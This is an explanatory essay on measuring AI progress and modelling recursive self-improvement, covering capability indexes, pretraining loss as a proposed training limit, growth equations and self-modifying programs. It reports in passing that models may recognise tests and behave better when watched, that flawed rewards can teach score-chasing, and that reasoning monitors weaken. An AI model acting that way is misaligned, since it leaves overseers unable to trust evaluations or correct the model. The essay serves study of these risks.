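Individual benchmarks quickly stop measuring progress. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, appeared in 2020. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had scored less than four points higher than GPT-4. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, there was little room left to improve, and anyone relying on MMLU would have concluded that AI progress had nearly stopped.

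*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks into a single scale and rates around 200 models on it. The research organization Epoch AI maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The formula multiplies *C* − *D* by a third number, α, which describes how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as models improve.

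Suppose α is 0.1, a model has a capability of 150, and guessing earns no points. The model should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 but only 12% on one with a difficulty of 170, so the harder benchmark has plenty of room to measure stronger models. Two models that never took the same test can appear on one scale, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

Epoch AI set the scale of its index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and could have chosen other values without changing how the models compare. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. These scores resemble IQ scores but are unrelated to them. An IQ of 154 would place a person in the top one in 6,000, but the index compares models only with other models, so nobody knows what an average person or a research scientist would score.

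The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues point out that developers can optimize a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general, that few benchmarks capture the complexity of real work, and that a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. Combining 40 benchmarks reduces the effect of one faulty test, but the index still can't account for an ability that none of them measures.

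No index value marks the start of self-improvement, but Ho and colleagues suggest watching for scores to start rising faster, as they should if AI began to automate AI research. In simulations, their method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

Progress has already sped up enough to set off such an alarm, without full automation of research. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Human researchers can evidently speed up progress with a good new method, so an acceleration alone is not enough to identify its cause. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score, but not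 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that is arguably the closest of the four measures to AI research.

### Pachocki's case for pretraining loss

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

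*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts the next token after the first stage of training. If the model gives a probability of *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The published figure is the average loss over text the model has not seen, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on November 22, 2026. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked its models' perplexity privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it had used a sample of its own code kept out of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, gives several of the later values. The typical probability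 in the table is a geometric average.

| Model or range | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. At that loss, a model's typical probability is about ten percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which could not reliably do school mathematics.

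*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, very large amounts of data. If so, prediction loss measures the source of a model's abilities more directly than any benchmark. Loss can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, reaches a ceiling more slowly than a benchmark does, and might help researchers anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test.

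*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's central proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Pachocki expects that practice to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to become better at recognizing tests.

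The limits may matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss on OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the recent rate, loss would fall from the level of OpenAI's unreleased November model to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. This is a rough projection from less than a year of data, but it fits Pachocki's expectations. He thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

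A loss of 0.70 is still a guess about a threshold. Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear there. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers can set the threshold for mathematics at 0.76 only because they have seen models on both sides of it. To set one for self-improvement, they would also need to see models on both sides, so a model would already have crossed it.

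The recent acceleration may also come partly from how OpenAI measures loss, as Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small. Newer models also train more heavily on code, so they might improve faster on code than on other text. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing loss figures for his company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

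The most serious problem is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. The values below come from his charts, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss on its maker's own code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
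| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's unreleased August model predicts code better than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly lower. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training.

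Like Epoch's public scores, the index scores in the table are not like IQs, and the two sets of scores should not be mixed. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes covering Anthropic's version of the index, says that this version includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with few links between those and the public results. Anthropic also ran its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in the form available to the public, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

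The two companies' losses are even less comparable. A loss of 0.225 at Anthropic does not mean that its model predicts three times as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.732. Each company tests on its own code, which may be easier or harder to predict, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the document into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Developers can correct for the difference in tokens by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still need to test on the same text.

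Kaplan's second objection is that a limit would give developers a reason to make loss look worse. They could change the last part of pretraining, or add a training goal other than predicting the next token, without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example: a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity, but could otherwise be extremely capable. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could deliberately sabotage the measure, but thinks it would be harder to game than most alternatives.

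The third objection concerns safety. Kaplan expects that if developers could not improve pretraining, they would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of what its developers want. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, where lower scores mean less bad behavior, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, and may have behaved better for that reason. He accepts part of OpenAI's worry about pretraining, that stronger pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read, but he argues that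 better pretraining also improves the monitors.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress. For 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured how well the underlying pretrained model predicted new text. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was about the same for code, web pages and other text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its curve.

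Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. If it does, a limit on loss would cut their pace of progress by about half at most. The effect could well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into the later stages. The release date in his formula also reflects anything else that changed over those 18 months, including more computing time per answer and training aimed at the benchmarks.

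Pachocki and Kaplan both want other measures besides loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. These last measurements are the most relevant to self-improvement. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and suggests a delay of some days before a company uses a new model for AI research. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post would limit that research directly, because a company that stops at a given loss can keep discovering better training methods and use them all as soon as the limit lifts.

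Kaplan thinks loss is at least more informative than the amount of computing used in training, which several American laws use to decide which models to regulate. Most Claude models of 2026, including some of the best, were trained with fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations those laws specify, as better algorithms compensated for the smaller amount of computing.

### Equal steps on one scale, growing steps on another

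Loss and the Epoch index disagree partly because they measure different things. Ord also points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine how far apart the systems are.

Chess illustrates the problem. Players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating. Ignoring draws, a player who leads by *d* points has odds of winning of 10<sup>d/400</sup> to 1. Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

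| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning barely increases after eight years. All three columns describe the same games, and no more chess results could settle which one shows the "true" rate of progress.

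General measures of AI have the same problem. The time horizon has grown exponentially, but its logarithm has risen much more steadily, and Epoch AI uses the logarithm when it looks for accelerations. The formula behind the Epoch index also assumes an S-shaped curve, which sets the size of the gaps between models. A different S-shaped curve could put the models in nearly the same order with different gaps.

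A jump that looks sudden can therefore come from the choice of scale. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets 95% of steps right will finish the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A graph of finished tasks would show a sudden jump, even though the model was already good at single steps and improved only slightly.

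The leap still matters to someone who needs finished tasks. If AI research depends on long chains of correct steps, a smooth improvement in reliability could abruptly change how much research AI can do. That would be a real threshold, even though no ability had changed abruptly. Anyone who claims that self-improvement "suddenly" begins at some level should therefore specify what jumps, such as the number of successful experiments per month.

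The choice of scale also affects what counts as an intelligence explosion. If a measure of ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth is clearly speeding up. But if the measure doubles every year, its yearly gains get larger while its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so progress could be described as either speeding up or constant, depending on the scale.

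### When a measure goes to infinity

Ord finds that the choice of scale matters less for one extreme kind of growth. In some models of self-improvement, ability rises to infinity by a definite date. If one measure of ability does this, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that must grow without limit whenever the first does. People who use different measures of this kind will agree on whether a model predicts infinite growth, though they may disagree about whether progress was speeding up beforehand.

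The measures stop agreeing when one of them has a ceiling. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. An AI that fails on one task in ten averages ten tasks per failure. At 99% reliability the figure is 100, at 99.9% it is 1,000, and at 100% it is infinite. A graph of the time between failures could therefore go to infinity on the same day that a graph of reliability reached 100%. Perfect reliability is difficult but not paradoxical. Ord compares this to a mistake in the early study of black holes, when a mathematical description went to infinity at the edge of the hole. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came only from their choice of coordinates.

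METR's time horizon behaves much like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning after training or learn from a few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing. An infinite horizon also would not necessarily shorten the time needed to develop each new AI system, on which Ord's account of explosive growth depends.

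The same caution applies to growth in the computing power available to AI, even when more efficient software is counted as extra computing power. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that where no program can check the answers, performance might level off however much computing power a system has. Even infinite growth on this measure would then not necessarily produce a system that is better than people at everything.

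## Growth models of when progress feeds itself

A test score measures one AI system's ability, but the speed of AI progress also depends on how many copies a company can run, how hard the remaining problems are and how long each new version takes to build. Economists developed equations for processes like this to explain how research drives growth. Several researchers have recently used them to ask when AI research would begin to speed itself up.

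### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

*A* is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much research work it can do on a given set of chips, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *R* is the research effort put into improving it, and δ sets the overall pace.

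The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them work on the same idea or wait for one another, so λ is usually lower. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 74%.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and they can make each one only once. AI developers, for instance, have already deleted the duplicated text from their training data. Each doubling of software quality reduces the percentage growth that a given effort produces by 29% if β is 0.5, and by half if β is 1.

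With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles whenever *A* does. If λ is 0.8, the larger workforce speeds up research by 74%. If β is 0.5, the increased difficulty of finding new ideas offsets part of that gain, and the growth rate still rises by 23%. If β is 1, it more than offsets the gain, and the growth rate falls by 13%.

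Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When it is above one, each doubling of total effort more than doubles software quality.

### What full automation would and would not guarantee

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do every task in AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed.

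In the simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if ideas get much harder | Time taken | Papers needed if ideas get slightly harder | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
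| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, while the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it takes one and a half times as many, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last. Those times add up to eight months, so the example implies an infinite number of doublings by then. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow the process at some stage, though perhaps only after enormous progress.

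Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In these models, it follows only if returns are above one. If returns are lower, full automation could still cause a large jump in the speed of research. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough computing power to train a leading AI system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Suppose the software then doubles in quality in one month and returns are 0.7. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but the software still improves 32-fold in the first 300 days.

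The first AI able to do all the research might need too much computing for this. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it might take thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts until the software became more efficient.

Researchers can estimate returns before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.6 for the amount of data that a reinforcement-learning system needs. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training run, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers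 also had more and more chips to experiment with while the software improved. The value 1 lies well inside that range, so the evidence does not show whether full automation would set off an explosion.

### Why many students do not add up to one great researcher

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Hall likewise doubted whether a large number of machines of ordinary intelligence could do the work of scientists.

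Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. AI then contributes in two ways:

- The *automation share*, which Tadepalli calls capability, is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is the amount of work that AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Hiring more students is like raising efficiency because it gets more done on the tasks students can do but doesn't help with the others. Within each task, the model keeps the older assumption that doing the task better is equivalent to doing more of it. That is reasonable for fixing bugs but doubtful for choosing a research direction, where many mediocre choices may be less useful than one good one.

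The tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on the whole process. If α is the automation share, unlimited AI labor can multiply research output by at most

1/(1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

The number σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When σ is zero, extra work cannot compensate at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI, which makes the exponent about 2.56. Automating 50% of tasks then multiplies research by at most 2<sup>2.56</sup>, or about 5.9. Automating 90% multiplies it by at most 10<sup>2.56</sup>, or about 366.

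Automating half of the tasks can more than double output for two reasons. First, people move to the remaining half and do twice as much on each task. Second, the abundant AI work partly makes up for the work that is still scarce. For example, a researcher who can have every variant of an idea tested doesn't need to choose among them so carefully.

In reality, AI labor is limited, and the formula for limited labor gives much smaller numbers. The table below applies that formula to a laboratory whose chips supply a given amount of AI labor for each unit of human labor. It shows the laboratory's research output as a multiple of what its people could produce alone.

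| AI labor relative to human labor | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 900 times | 5.8 | 200 | 870 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, making it a hundred times as efficient raises output only from 4.2 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. When there is nine times as much AI labor as human labor, automating more than 90% of the tasks adds nothing, because the laboratory has ten times its original workforce and rearranging the work can't raise output more than tenfold. A wider range of abilities and more AI labor therefore can't substitute for each other.

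For an explosion, both have to improve quickly enough. Each time the total research effort doubles, the labor that a chip supplies has to more than double, and so does the ceiling. In symbols,

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the technology level *A* rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%. Tadepalli calls η efficiency returns and μ capability returns. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

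At a σ of 0.61, the ceiling doubles each time the share of tasks left to people falls by about 24%, for example from 50% to 38% and then to 29%. AI never automates research completely in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

### How close the estimates come

Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

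Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automation share from METR's time horizon. This assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a person. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli counts slightly less than half of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from using more computing power in training.

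To allow for errors in these inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, those where both returns were above one. Tadepalli warns that this figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

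The efficiency figure averages four estimates that differ widely. Three put growth between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is about 9% a year. It counts only improvements that help small and large training runs equally, but most of the gains they found came from methods that work better in larger runs. Used alone, their figure would give efficiency returns of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

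The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is less reliable than it looks. The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Including every task of more than an hour lowers the estimate to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead, so that no task can make up for another, lowers it to about 1.3, and making both changes lowers it to about 0.5. The estimate also assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks at the same proportional rate, which might not hold if the last few are of a different kind.

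### Do experiments set the pace?

All the computing power in Tadepalli's model goes into running AI researchers. In reality, AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage of chips could stop an explosion even if AI did all the thinking. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. A million AI researchers might choose those experiments much better than people do, but they would still get only 100 results a month.

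Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends largely on whether thinking can replace experiments. They measure this with an elasticity of substitution, like σ in Tadepalli's model but between research computing and researchers' labor. If it is above one, better thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, and Eth and Davidson's condition for an explosion applies. If it is below one, a fixed supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

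They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying far more computing per employee. These companies did, and the estimate was 2.58, well above one.

Whitfill and Wu then counted large experiments instead of raw computing power. Calculations had become cheaper, but leading models had grown so much that an experiment near their size cost more relative to a researcher's pay. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

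Both estimates rest on poor data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of what the company used for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a company could always run the same number of large experiments, which is a serious problem for an estimate of how companies respond to the cost of those experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

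In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) analyze the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly one. Extra thinking always helps, but less than it would if the number of experiments grew with it. They estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so only a third of the usual returns would remain. Tadepalli lists their central estimate for language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. A third of that is 0.63, with a range of 0.36 to 1.07.

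Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little training.

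Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. An experiment that would have been impressive in 2020 may reveal little about a method that works only in the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress came from methods suited to larger training runs, which is a reason to worry. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might invent many such methods but be unable to use them. Cunningham and colleagues offer the more hopeful explanation that researchers may have looked for these methods because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, researchers might look for and find different ones.

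Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Company accounts cannot isolate the effect of computing power, because successful laboratories tend to acquire more chips and more good researchers at the same time.

### The time each cycle takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping researchers find the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build another. Ord calls this delay the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth can become infinite, even in theory.

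Ord uses an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Adding up the times gives

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

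An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to train and test a system. The cycles last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one lasts a month. By the end of year four, AI has doubled its speed six times and is 64 times as fast. Its speed then doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 every year.

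Growth can become infinite by a particular date only if infinitely many cycles of improvement finish before then. If every cycle takes a year, the AI completes only ten in ten years, and its ability is still finite however much it gains in each. The cycles have to get shorter, and quickly enough that their total length stays finite. If they last one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, 30 of them fit into the first four years, but their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date.

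Ord thinks it very unlikely that self-improvement cycles can become arbitrarily short. An AI can already rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but these tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so improving them alone would soon stop helping. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

Eth and Davidson agree that training time would slow an explosion but doubt that it would prevent one. If training took two months and software then became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut the next training run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. Repeating this would shorten the runs further. Other delays would remain. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five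 minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

If there is a shortest cycle, Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. At first, AI would improve at an ordinary rate while people did the research. Growth would then accelerate as AI took over the research and the cycles became shorter. Once the cycles could get no shorter, growth might settle at a much faster steady rate until the technology approached its limits. On this account, only the middle phase is an intelligence explosion in the sense of progress that keeps speeding up, but more improvement could come after it than during it. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade's progress into each year.

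This makes it difficult to confirm an explosion from early data, since returns may later cross one in either direction. Ord recommends that leading AI companies report how long their development cycles take, because a shrinking cycle would provide evidence beyond the returns themselves.

### Where the models put the threshold

Tadepalli's two conditions describe the long-run direction of progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If returns to research are about one, the loop can accelerate by itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

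They find that research productivity has recently risen by at most about 9% per point, even taking at face value the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. This is an average over 16 points of progress, and the latest points may have helped more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is compatible with Tadepalli's, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself now could become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

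An acceleration might also be brief if AI is good at improving only some of the calculations that go into training a model. Once those take almost no compute, progress would slow again until somebody improved the others.

The feedback Hall described between better AI and money can also strengthen the loop, because the money can pay for more chips and data. So a laboratory could still accelerate even if its software loop is too weak to sustain itself, although buying chips and building data centers takes longer than changing code.

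None of these conditions refers to human-level general ability. An AI could match people at every research task and still fail to start an explosion if good ideas ran out too quickly or there were too few chips to test them. An AI well short of human level in most fields could help start one if it was cheap to run and kept taking over research tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities whose results a computer can easily check, such as making training code more efficient.

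## Experiments in which AI improves AI

Researchers using growth models have to infer the strength of the self-improvement loop from indirect figures, such as staff numbers and software trends. Another approach is to build a small loop and see how far it runs. How much such an experiment shows depends on what the AI changed, who or what judged the changes, which parts stayed fixed, and whether the gains kept coming.

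### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that looked for new mathematical concepts. It followed heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next and deciding which results were interesting. Under one rule, if some, but not all, examples of a concept were also examples of a second concept, AM defined the overlap as a new concept. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces AM's discovery of prime numbers to this rule. AM found that some factorizations are pairs, made those a separate concept, and examined the numbers they came from.

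AM eventually stopped producing useful ideas. Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, thought this happened because AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat therefore designed his next program, Eurisko, to explore heuristics as another subject, which proved much harder than he had expected.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains the difficulty. AM worked by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, each of which represented a mathematical concept. Lisp and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful concept. Heuristics have no such relation to Lisp, so the same kinds of change to a good heuristic almost always produced a useless one. To solve this, Lenat created a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labeled parts, so that small changes would usually make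 sense.

Eurisko had some successes with this language, including a fleet that won a tournament of the game Traveller, as the journalist George Johnson describes. But a person had supplied the language. Eurisko could also edit its own control code, the part that decided what to work on next, but Lenat reports that this "always resulted in bugs".

Haase partly rebuilt both programs and concluded that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if it can build on the new concepts it produces. One AM rule took lists of the same length and made them identical by replacing every element with the same symbol. Lenat saw that these lists could stand for numbers and named them accordingly. But the rule needed lists whose elements differed, and the lists it produced had identical elements, so AM used it only once.

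Hall listed the two programs among the evidence against a universal level of learning. They are weak evidence because it is unclear why they stalled. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich noted that Lenat's explanation had shifted from missing heuristics to how the program represented them, and criticized the field for not running experiments to find the cause.

### Rewriting the software around a fixed model

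A language model that writes code relies on other software, which gives it instructions, lets it open and edit files, and controls when it retries. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite this software while the model stayed the same. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

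In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test attempts, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The new version took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Because the archive kept weaker versions too, the search could build on a change that did not improve scores at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

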